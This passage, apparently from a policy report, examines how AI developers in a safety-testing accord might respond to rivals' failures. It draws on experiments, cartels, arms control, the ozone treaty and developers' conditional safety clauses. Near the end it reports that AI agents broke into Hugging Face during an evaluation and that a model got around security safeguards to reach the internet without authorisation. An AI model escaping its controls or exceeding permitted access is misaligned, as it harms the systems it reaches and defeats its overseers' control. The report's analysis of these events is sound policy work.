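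### When players see only a noisy signal

Players in these games could see the move their partner ended up making. Developers may see less, perhaps only an accident rate or a rumour. Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, studied a prisoner's dilemma in which pairs saw only a number that tended to be higher when both had cooperated. The experiment had five levels of noise, from a perfectly clear signal to no signal, and the games lasted ten rounds on average.

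Cooperation fell as noise rose. At the three lower levels of noise, where theory allows cooperation, players achieved less than they would have in the best equilibrium. At the two higher levels, where the best equilibrium involves no cooperation, they still cooperated somewhat. With experience, players became more cooperative when noise was low and less cooperative when it was high. Early goodwill in a testing agreement may therefore be a poor predictor of how the agreement will fare after several rounds of poor information.

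In all but one version, the simplest rule fitted the players' behaviour best, which was to cooperate if the latest number was above some threshold and defect if it was below. This resembles the trigger price in Green and Porter's cartel, except that players went back to cooperating as soon as the number rose above the threshold, without waiting for a fixed punishment period to end.

People were more patient in a later experiment. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) compared perfect information with noisy signals that were either public or private. People sustained cooperation in all three cases, and used more complex and more lenient strategies when information was imperfect. The result for private signals is encouraging because, in the earlier example of private evidence, a developer had no reason to punish in response to an alarm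 that only it had seen. People in the laboratory cooperated despite such difficulties, but a company might not when large sums are at stake.

Responding quickly is less useful when information is poor. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo had pairs of players act as firms choosing how much to produce, and varied how long players had to wait before changing their output. Reacting fast normally helps firms collude, because a cheat has less time to profit, but this advantage disappeared when players saw only a noisy price. A developer that hurries to answer a suspected breach before its rival's launch may likewise be acting on too little evidence.

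Bereby-Meyer and Roth found that random variation in payoffs also made players much slower to learn to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, even though they could see each other's past choices perfectly. Safety testing has similarly noisy payoffs, because most skipped tests cause no visible accident and most completed ones prevent none that anybody notices. Developers may therefore learn very little from experience alone about the value of an agreement.

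### Punishing people who complied

A false alarm can also lead people to punish a particular member of their group. In a *public good game*, each member decides whether to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone, including those who contribute nothing. Experimenters often let members see who contributed and then pay to reduce another member's earnings.

In games with many rounds, *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2012) varied the accuracy of information about who had contributed and the severity of punishment. When the information was accurate, more severe punishment left groups better off, even after subtracting its costs. In the version with errors, a contributor had a 10 per cent chance of appearing to the others as a free rider. Allowing ordinary punishment then lowered average earnings, and the loss persisted to the end of the games. With severe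 punishment, earnings were about the same as in groups that couldn't punish at all, because the gains from extra cooperation offset the cost of the punishments.

A 10 per cent error rate does so much damage partly because most people in a cooperative group contribute. As compliance with an agreement rises, a larger share of its punishments falls on members that kept to it. Suppose 90 out of 100 members contribute and every free rider is correctly identified, but 10 per cent of contributors are mistaken for free riders. Then 9 contributors and 10 free riders appear to have given nothing, so nearly half of those who look guilty are innocent. If 98 members contribute, the innocent share rises to 83 per cent.

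Ambrus and Greiner (2019), in *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, found that groups cooperated more and earned more when they decided on punishments by majority vote than when members punished one another individually, whether or not their information was accurate. They suggest that voting helps mainly by reducing antisocial punishment.

Voting could also protect a testing agreement against mistaken beliefs if developers have independent sources of information. Suppose each of five rivals has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly believing that a sixth has skipped its test. The chance that at least one of them believes this is 41 per cent, but the chance that three or more do is only 0.9 per cent. Voting adds no protection if all five rely on the same faulty report.

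### Language models as players

Researchers have also had language models play these games to test how the models might advise people or act for them. Fifteen models each played against a copy of themselves in 2,009 scenarios based on a catalogue of AI risks. In prisoner's dilemma scenarios, such as an arms race in autonomous weapons, both copies cooperated 44 per cent of the time. Stating the payoffs as numbers made the models more likely to reach a Nash equilibrium and less likely to reach the outcome with the highest total payoff. Instructions describing a contract with penalties, a mediator or side payments made the best joint outcome 14 to 18 percentage points more common.

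Each game had a single round and no errors, so a model never had to decide whether to forgive. Playing against a copy is also unusual, because companies can't count on their rivals to reason exactly as they do. These results describe particular models under particular instructions. They would matter for a testing agreement if developers let such models decide how to respond to a rival's missed test, and those responses would then need to be tested over many rounds with errors.

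### From anonymous pairs to six companies

The most obvious limitation of the experiments with people is their small prizes. In the AI race experiment, only a few pounds were at stake, and a setback meant losing a bonus. Companies have far more to gain from winning and far more to lose in a catastrophe, which could make them either more or less cautious than the participants. The experiment also left out harm to other people, which safety tests mainly exist to prevent. Participants had made no promises to each other, so choosing Unsafe didn't break an agreement or embarrass anyone.

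The short length of the games is less of a problem than the players' anonymity. A company that releases three models a year would take three years to play nine rounds, and many managers probably don't plan much further ahead than that. But players who never meet again have no reputation to protect and can't explain themselves, whereas the signatories of the White House accord have committed to regular meetings. A developer that botches a test can call its rivals, show them the records and offer to repeat it. The experiment with visible intentions suggests that this should make them more forgiving. However, companies that know one another may also remember old grievances, and they have more reason than strangers in a laboratory to doubt a convenient explanation.

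For these reasons, the percentages in the experiments are poor guides to how often companies would skip tests. Comparisons between versions of the same experiment are more useful, because everything except the feature of interest stays roughly the same. The finding that people become more lenient when they know errors occur is more likely to apply to companies than the figure of 77 per cent is.

The step from two players to six is especially uncertain. Suppose an opponent's Unsafe choice raises the chance of an Unsafe reply from 50 to 65 per cent, as in the exploratory analysis, and that the whole effect is causal. In a pair, the effect of one extra Unsafe choice would then fade quickly, leading on average to 0.15 more in the next round, 0.0225 in the round after that, and fewer than 0.2 in total.

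With six companies, the result depends on how each one responds to five rivals at once. If each company responds to every rival as strongly as the participants responded to their only opponent, one unsafe choice leads to 0.75 further unsafe choices in the next round and about 3 in total. If each responds only to the average behaviour of its rivals, the total stays below 0.2. An experiment with pairs can't distinguish between these cases, and a six-member testing agreement would be much more fragile if companies responded to each rival separately.

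## Cartels, arms control and the ozone treaty

Four long-running agreements offer some evidence of how organisations that have dealt with one another for years respond to a suspected violation, which experiments with pairs of strangers can't show. They are an American railway cartel of the 1880s, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, and the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Because these weren't experiments, it is easier to establish what happened after a violation than why.

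The four cases bear on a dispute among treaty scholars about whether parties mainly need help to comply or mainly need to fear the consequences of not complying.

### Help or punishment

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that states seldom break treaties on purpose. The text may be ambiguous, so both sides can defend what they did. A state may lack the money or expertise to keep its promise, especially if it has to change the conduct of private firms. The changes may also take years, so a state that is on its way to complying looks as if it has failed. Chayes and Chayes compare treaties with speed limits. Most American communities seem comfortable with drivers who average perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit, and try only to keep speeding within acceptable levels. Chayes and Chayes think treaty sanctions are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use.

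Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that a good record of compliance may only reflect easy promises. They imagine a school board member who counts the mistakes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent. She finds equally few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra that rehearses less may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely negotiate ones they expect to break.

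On this view, the key feature of a treaty is its *depth of cooperation*, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two states that each start with tariffs of 100 per cent and have a discount factor of 0.95. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty. A cut of 5 per cent needs the threat of a two-period punishment. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even a permanent one can't support a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

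Downs and colleagues treat high compliance as their opponents' main finding, but Chayes and Chayes say that nobody can measure the general level of compliance. They assume that states tend to comply because the assumption is useful for improving treaties. Still, the point about depth applies directly to testing agreements. A company that already pays for outside audits gives up almost nothing by promising them, so a perfect compliance record would be poor evidence that it would also delay a valuable launch.

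### Price wars on the railways

Between 1880 and 1886, the Joint Executive Committee tried to keep up the price of carrying grain by rail from Chicago to the east coast. This was a deep commitment in Downs and colleagues' sense, because each railway could have won business by charging less.

When the price was low in a given week, demand may have been weak, costs may have fallen, or the railways' cartel may have broken down. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly data to separate these explanations. He modelled demand and the railways' costs, and allowed the railways to switch between cooperating and competing. He tested and rejected the hypothesis that changes in demand and costs alone explained the prices and quantities. The railways had therefore alternated between cooperation and price wars.

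This doesn't settle what set off the price wars, because a war that follows a real secret discount and one that follows a false alarm both appear in the data as a switch to competition. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, compared two possible explanations. The first is Green and Porter's theory that weak demand sets off price wars. The second is Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner's theory that undercutting is most tempting when demand is high, so the cartel has to lower its price then. Ellison's estimates give some support to Green and Porter.

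Ellison also investigated whether members had secretly cut prices, which would not happen in Green and Porter's equilibrium. He and Porter agree that cooperation sometimes broke down, but Porter's test doesn't require anyone to have cheated, while Ellison treats cheating as an open question. Economists have had weekly figures and a century of hindsight to study that question, and a developer that has heard a rumour about a rival's audit will know much less than they do.

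Some price cuts may have been responses to changes in the market rather than cheating or punishment. When the Great Lakes were free of ice, ships competed with the railways to carry grain. *Cartel stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886* found that the approaching opening of the lakes, unexpected changes in demand and the arrival of new railways all helped to explain reductions in the cartel's official rate. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, also rebuilt Porter's model to allow for expected cycles in demand. A testing agreement could face similar pressure from developers that never signed it. If its members shortened their tests together because an outsider was about to launch, an observer might mistake this for a collapse of the agreement.

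The cartel survived its price wars, but *The JEC Revisited* describes frequent breakdowns and renegotiations. The paper compares the railways with the express companies of the same period, whose cartel never broke down. The railways were heavily in debt, while the express companies were creditors. In a modified version of the repeated game, debt makes a cartel harder to sustain. Two cartels are too few to establish that debt was the cause, but the comparison suggests that groups with similar agreements may respond very differently to suspicion because of their finances.

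### A radar in the wrong place

The ABM Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against nuclear missiles and set up the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet delegates could discuss doubts about compliance in private. According to *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000), the United States raised such doubts repeatedly, mostly about grey areas of the treaty, and the two governments settled several of them with agreed statements. One statement clarified what counted as testing "in ABM mode".

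Both governments exploited vague wording. In a separate agreement on missiles, they had promised not to use deliberate concealment that would impede verification. Chayes and Chayes recount that in the agreement's early years, the United States nevertheless put opaque shelters over missile silos while modifying them. A later treaty prohibited shelters that impeded verification.

To show that its tests of space-based defences complied with the ABM Treaty, the Reagan administration had a special legal unit in the Defense Department review each one against detailed internal rules. Chayes and Chayes believe that the administration applied the rules conscientiously. But the rules were secret, and they relied on design features that outsiders couldn't necessarily observe. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same basis. An AI company that certifies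 its own tests against unpublished standards is asking its rivals to trust it in the same way.

The radar at Krasnoyarsk was a much clearer violation. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. In 1983 the United States accused the Soviet Union of building one in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east across Soviet territory. The Soviet government claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space.

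American officials considered declaring the radar a material breach, which would have given the United States legal grounds to suspend or end the treaty. A document in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988* records the arguments against doing so. Four years had passed since the radar's discovery, and the United States had already called it a serious violation and demanded its removal. There was some evidence that work had stopped, and Soviet officials had hinted that they might dismantle the radar as part of a new treaty on strategic weapons.

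The United States put pressure on the Soviet Union without leaving the ABM Treaty. In July 1988, shortly after presidential advisers had recommended declaring a material breach, the Soviet government offered to dismantle the radar while still denying a violation. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* presents the offer as a response to the recommendation. A review conference in August ended without a settlement, so the terms evidently didn't satisfy the United States. The United States then declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" while the radar stood, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

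In September 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, promised to remove the radar without conditions. A month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). Demolition had begun by May 1990 (Los Angeles Times, *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990).

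The ABM Treaty remained in force throughout the dispute. The United States withdrew in 2002, as its terms allowed, to build missile defences that the treaty prohibited.

Both sides of the scholarly dispute can cite this case in support. Chayes and Chayes point out that apart from Krasnoyarsk, the alleged Soviet violations were all debatable, and that American leaders tolerated some of them because the central bargain held. Neither country had deployed the kind of defence the treaty existed to prevent. But the Soviet Union removed the radar because it wanted a strategic arms treaty and the United States had made the radar an obstacle to one, not simply because someone clarified the text. Dai notes that Downs and colleagues found the expectation of punishment important in some American–Soviet arms agreements, even though these contained no formal enforcement provisions.

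The United States responded by keeping the existing treaty and withholding agreement on the next one, rather than using a trigger strategy of the kind discussed earlier. It could therefore put pressure on the Soviet Union without losing the restraint that already protected it. Developers could similarly withhold shared research or joint projects from a company that skipped a test, while continuing to test their own models.

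The case also shows the value of giving a violator an easy way out. While Soviet officials still denied the violation, the American memo *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* considered letting them reuse parts of the radar elsewhere and issuing a joint statement on the treaty. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Shevardnadze complained that Soviet officials would have preferred confidential talks but had gone public because of American accusations. The complaint was convenient for a government still hiding the truth, and private talks had been possible for years without producing a confession.

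Shevardnadze eventually told the American secretary of state that the Soviet Union had chosen the site for convenience and to save money, according to Arms Control Wonk (2019). The violation was deliberate, but apparently not a step towards a secret national missile defence. The United States had no reliable way of knowing this in 1983.

The Soviet Union had already built similar radars up to 400 kilometres from the border, arguably still on the edge of its territory, and the United States had not reacted. Chayes and Chayes report speculation that this lack of response encouraged the Soviet Union to choose a site even further inland. If so, the Soviet Union acted like the developer in the earlier example that cut its testing hours until it had used up the tolerance.

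### Help, warnings and suspension under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to halve their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, by 2000. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out entirely. They also have a formal procedure for suspected violations, which UNEP's *Annex IV* sets out. (UNEP is the United Nations Environment Programme.) In outline, it works as follows:

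1. A country that doubts another's compliance writes to the treaty's secretariat and includes supporting evidence. A country can also report its own failure.
2. The secretariat sends an accusation to the accused country within two weeks, and that country can reply.
3. An Implementation Committee examines the case and makes recommendations.
4. The Meeting of the Parties decides what to do.

UNEP's *Annex V* lists three kinds of measures the parties can take. They can offer assistance, such as training, technology, money or help with collecting data. They can also issue a caution or suspend specific rights under the treaty, including those connected with trade and funding.

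This procedure addresses several problems from the earlier models. The accused country has a chance to correct a false alarm before the others react. Everyone then works from the same decision, which makes rounds of mutual retaliation less likely.

In 2025, Israel reported to the committee that it had consumed 4.33 tons of hydrochlorofluorocarbons in 2024, above its limit of 1.6 tons. (The tons are weighted by how much each substance can damage the ozone layer.) According to UNEP's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations*, the committee noted Israel's explanation and that Israel was preparing a plan to return to compliance but had not had time to submit it before the meeting. As in the earlier model of self-reporting, a mild response like this gives a country less reason to hide a failure.

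North Korea's case has gone less smoothly. It failed to explain deviations in its figures for 2023 and 2024, although the committee had urged it to do so. Three earlier decisions had warned it, so far without success, that the parties would consider suspension measures if it didn't return to compliance. Those measures could include restrictions on its supply of the same chemicals, according to UNEP.

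The early history of the treaty supports Chayes and Chayes. Four years after the signing, only about half the members had fully reported their annual consumption, as required. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that lacked the knowledge or technical expertise to collect the data. Punishing them would not have produced the data. The parties and the secretariat worked hard to help them, with some success.

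But this success doesn't show that help alone would have been enough, because countries also faced possible suspension. It is also hard to judge how deep the commitment to halve and then end the use of a chemical was, because that depends on how quickly countries would have given it up without the treaty.

The ozone treaty's non-compliance procedure is still in use. The Implementation Committee held its seventy-sixth meeting in July 2026, according to UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026).

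### Responsible Care without sanctions

Responsible Care is the closest of the four cases to the White House accord, because it was a voluntary safety programme among competing companies. The American chemical industry created it in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole industry, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990.

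Members of the industry's trade association had to adopt codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes described what companies should do but let each company set its own targets. Companies assessed their own progress once a year, and outsiders didn't have to verify it. By the time of the study described below, the association had not expelled any member for failing to meet the requirements. It offered help to companies that seemed slow, an approach that one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

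King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members became cleaner faster than other chemical companies. They used official reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996, and weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

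Companies that polluted more than others in the same branch of the industry were more likely to be members. King and Lenox suggest two possible reasons: these companies had more to learn, and membership shielded them from outside pressure. Heavy polluters usually improve faster than clean companies. After accounting for this, King and Lenox found that members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members.

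The negative result is uncertain. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for all the lasting differences between companies. That method estimates the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start. But no version of the analysis showed that membership made companies improve faster.

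The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the ten years. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members' rate of improvement stayed about the same. An observer who looked only at members' emissions could easily have credited the programme with the decline.

This case fits Downs and colleagues better than Chayes and Chayes. The association used meetings, advice and peer pressure, much the same tools that Chayes and Chayes recommend, yet its members did no better than other companies. However, many members were large companies that presumably had the resources to reduce pollution, so help was less likely to matter to them than to a poor country collecting ozone data.

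The programme also shows that an agreement's survival is weak evidence that it works. It did not collapse amid accusations, as a weakest-link agreement might, perhaps because its members had little reason to accuse one another. They could comply by submitting their assessments, whether or not they became cleaner. An AI testing agreement could last for years in the same way if every signatory accepted the others' token tests.

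King and Lenox contrast the programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an association that other researchers credit with reducing the risk of accidents at American nuclear plants. The Institute had fewer members, and they competed less. It could also pass its assessments to the federal nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down.

In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the chemical industry responded to the research by saying it had since replaced the old codes and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that effective programmes rely on pressure from governments or campaign groups, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

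### The agreements that are missing

All four agreements lasted long enough for researchers to study them. Agreements that fell apart after the first accusation, or that nobody signed because everyone expected cheating, left much less evidence.

This can make agreements seem sturdier than they are. Suppose that half of all new agreements are robust, with a 95 per cent chance of surviving any suspected violation, and the other half are fragile, with a 50 per cent chance. A new agreement then has a 72.5 per cent chance of surviving its first suspected violation. After three suspected violations, about half of the agreements remain, and 87 per cent of those are robust. Someone who studied only the survivors would put the chance of surviving another suspected violation at 89 per cent.

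Shallow agreements can survive for a different reason. Responsible Care could survive because it required so little, whereas a stricter version might have driven companies out or never attracted them. The record therefore overrepresents both unusually strong agreements and those that required very little. Four cases are too few to estimate how many there are of each.

### How AI testing differs

The table sets the four cases beside the White House accord.

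| Agreement | Parties | Evidence available to others | Time to respond or settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway cartel | A few railways | Weekly prices and quantities | Weeks |
| ABM Treaty | 2 states | Satellite images and other intelligence | About seven years for Krasnoyarsk |
| Montreal Protocol | Almost 200 states | Annual national reports | A year or more |
| Responsible Care | 130 to 160 companies in the study | Self-assessments and public emissions data | No sanctions applied |
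| White House accord | 6 companies | No duty to publish audit results | Weeks, to act before a launch |

The slow diplomacy that saved the ABM Treaty would do little about a skipped safety test. A company that releases three models a year would release about 21 in the seven years it took to resolve the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar. The Soviet Union could also undo its violation by tearing down the radar. A company can withdraw a model from its own service, but it can't recall copies that others have downloaded or undo any harm the model has caused.

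Safety tests are also harder to observe than the Krasnoyarsk radar, which was 30 storeys high. If a developer cancels an audit, the only evidence may be an email. King and Lenox could compare companies only because American law required them to report their emissions in detail, and they warn that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI developers would need to publish comparable test records before anyone could find out whether an accord's signatories tested more carefully than other companies.

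The arms treaties had only two parties, so the United States could hold up the next one on its own, and doing so mainly hurt the country it wanted to influence. To do the same, the accord's other five companies would have to agree on a penalty that affects the suspect alone, which should be easier for them than for the 130 or more members of Responsible Care. But competition law may hinder them. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often limit how far companies in an industry can penalise one another for breaking a collective agreement.

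## How AI developers have responded to one another's failures

Some AI developers' safety frameworks include a *conditional clause*, which lets the developer relax its own safeguards if a rival is less careful. The clause is a trigger strategy announced in advance, so its wording shows what evidence would trigger it and whether an honest mistake could.

### What the frameworks allow

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. This was its main promise, and it didn't depend on what rivals did. Version 3.0 of the policy ended it. Anthropic now lists the precautions it expects to take whatever other companies do. It separately recommends stricter ones for the whole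 industry, but won't commit to following them alone.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

- *Anthropic is in the lead.* If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
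- *Competitors have strong safety measures.* If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will at least match their precautions and will delay until it can.
- *A competitor has a better safeguard.* If there is strong evidence of this and Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

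A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has probably doubled the pace of AI progress.

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. The appendix instead lists the situations in which Anthropic must delay, and delay is optional in all others. The practical result may be similar, but the evidence required is very different. Anthropic can go ahead if it lacks strong evidence that all the relevant rivals are safe, even without proof that a rival has failed.

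Suppose three competitors have highly capable models and all take excellent precautions. If Anthropic has strong evidence of each competitor's precautions 90 per cent of the time, independently for each, it has strong evidence for all three only 73 per cent of the time. With five competitors, the figure is 59 per cent. The commitment can therefore lapse even when nobody has made a mistake. But it gives competitors a reason to be open, because a competitor that wants Anthropic to be more careful, or just slower, can make that more likely by publishing good evidence of its own precautions.

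In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed and assess that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This clause drew immediate criticism, according to Fortune (2025). Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership decides on safeguards and a board committee oversees those decisions, so OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the conditions.

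None of these conditions covers what happens when the rival repairs its safeguards. Suppose safeguards were scored out of 10 and the rival slipped from its usual 10 to 4. OpenAI could then drop to 5 if it judged that this added no meaningful risk. Once the rival was back at 10, OpenAI would no longer have its reason for the lower standard, but it has set no deadline for returning to the old one.

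In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, but it did not specify what evidence it would need.

| Framework | What a rival's conduct can change | Evidence needed | Could an innocent error have this effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic's duty to match its rivals, and to delay until it does, can lapse | No evidence of failure; a lack of strong evidence of safety is enough | Yes, and so could a false alarm or silence |
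| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI may lower its requirements | Rigorous confirmation that the risks have changed | Yes, if it leaves a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Google DeepMind may not adopt its own protocols | No stated standard | Possibly |

Anthropic's first two commitments apply only once a highly capable model exists or is close, which may now be the case. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this.

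Anthropic would struggle to show that it is the only developer in the lead. No paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has kept the lead for long, and models that anyone can download are only about four months behind closed ones, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors is therefore more likely to matter than its commitment about being in the lead, and it is also the one that depends on good evidence about every relevant rival.

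### One mistake under each framework

Suppose a rival of all three companies launches a highly capable model in January 2027. The rival meant to have the model audited but gave the auditor an earlier version. Three weeks after the launch, it discovers the mistake and announces it.

OpenAI's clause applies only if the rival's model lacks comparable safeguards, which a missed test doesn't prove. If the model's filters work and the rival monitors misuse as usual, OpenAI has no grounds for lowering its requirements. If the audit would have shown that the filters don't work, OpenAI may have grounds, even if the rival meant well.

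OpenAI would still have to judge that lowering its own requirements added no meaningful risk. That is easiest to argue for safeguards whose benefit depends on the least careful developer. Filters on OpenAI's model, for example, prevent less harm when a criminal can get the same help elsewhere. The argument fails if the rival withdraws its model within days, unless people have already downloaded copies. A false alarm shouldn't lead OpenAI to lower its requirements, because the company would have to confirm the facts first.

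Anthropic's commitment lapses much more easily. Suppose Anthropic had strong evidence that all its relevant competitors were careful, and was delaying its own model until it could match them. The rival's announcement of a fault undermines part of that evidence, so Anthropic no longer has a duty to delay, even though the rival is already repairing the fault. A credible rumour could end the duty weeks earlier, because the evidence would no longer be strong.

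Even then, Anthropic could keep delaying, as its policy expressly allows, and it would still have its own safety plans to carry out. If it justified going ahead mainly by pointing out that rivals' models already created similar risks, it would have to compare its safeguards with theirs in a risk report. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, would both have to approve the report.

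The rival's mistake might improve Anthropic's safeguards. If the rival responded by adding an easy automatic check that its auditor had the right version, and this was significantly better than Anthropic's procedure, Anthropic would be committed to making a significant effort to match it.

Google DeepMind's response is harder to predict. A company that once failed to follow its protocol has still adopted one, but the wording is loose enough for someone to argue otherwise.

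All three clauses apply whether or not the rival acted deliberately, and none gives the rival a right to reply before others act. The Montreal Protocol gives an accused country that right. A developer could add a similar step to its own framework without waiting for an industry agreement. For example, it could promise to ask the rival for an explanation and allow two weeks for an answer.

### Failures that developers have disclosed

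The best-documented small errors come from Anthropic itself. In October 2024, it reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had not always met the full letter of the requirements. Anthropic (2026) lists four shortcomings:

- It completed one set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced some placeholder tasks in its tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage might have required.
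- Some evaluations left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so they could have underestimated what it could do.
- It did not design the evaluations in one area to establish the safety margin that the policy called for.

Only the late evaluation clearly missed a deadline, though Anthropic called the definition of the interval ambiguous. Anthropic said the extra days had produced better evaluations, and judged that all four shortcomings posed minimal risk. That may well be right, but Anthropic was assessing its own conduct.

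Anthropic responded to the late evaluation by extending the interval from three months to six, arguing that this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. A longer interval makes an accidental delay less likely to become a violation, but it also gives a model more time to gain untested capabilities. If companies in an agreement could each lengthen their own deadlines after missing them, their compliance records would improve even without better testing.

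Some companies have published safety reports late or not at all. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its model card, a document that describes a model and its tests, until April. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without an equivalent report, saying it was not a frontier model. Outsiders could see that the documents were missing but not whether the companies had also skipped tests. Google's case also depended on what counts as a release, and OpenAI's on what counts as a frontier model.

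The failures disclosed in 2026 were more serious. In July, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation. Between July and September, Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed misconfigured evaluations. A misconfigured evaluation can cause harm by letting a model act on real systems while its testers believe it is confined to a simulated environment.

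Meta's and Google's cases both involved Irregular, a contractor that tests AI models for security risks. This may be an example of common-mode failure, in which one fault causes several failures, though two cases aren't enough to show that. The shared contractor also complicates any response by rivals, because a developer that punished Meta for its contractor's mistake might have hired the same contractor. It would do better to ask what went wrong and check its own tests.

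### What the rivals did next

Some pauses followed a developer's own failure. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. A developer that pauses to repair its own fault resembles a player using contrite tit-for-tat. But OpenAI had reasons to pause even without rivals, since a model that escapes its controls endangers the company training it.

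Rivals have also matched one another's promises. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company and check its safety practices. OpenAI made a similar commitment days later. OpenAI was responding to a rival's new precaution rather than a failure, but its response shows that competition can spread promises of greater care as well as the unsafe choices in the laboratory race. Both companies still had to agree with evaluators on what the promise meant.

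Anthropic's largest known concession came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that the company had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes the six-week delay as a precaution, not a response to an incident. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and announced a 14-day wait before using newly trained ones for research on their successors.

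The delay was only partial. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety. Amodei said the delay could last longer if security work had not progressed enough by January.

A developer using a strict trigger strategy would have cut its testing or sped up after OpenAI's failures. Anthropic slowed down instead, although it had warned investors that its safety measures could put it behind less constrained competitors. This is mildly encouraging but a poor test of how Anthropic responds to a rival's failure, because Amodei denied that any incident had caused the delay, and Anthropic had also had failures. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay the same day proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human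 intelligence. Accounts of the essay don't mention a matching delay.

No developer is known to have publicly relaxed its safeguards because of a particular failure by a rival. The closest case is Anthropic, which changed its policy in February and justified the change by what competitors might do. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. The policy describes a scenario in which one company pauses and less careful ones set the pace, but adds that "this situation has not yet arisen".

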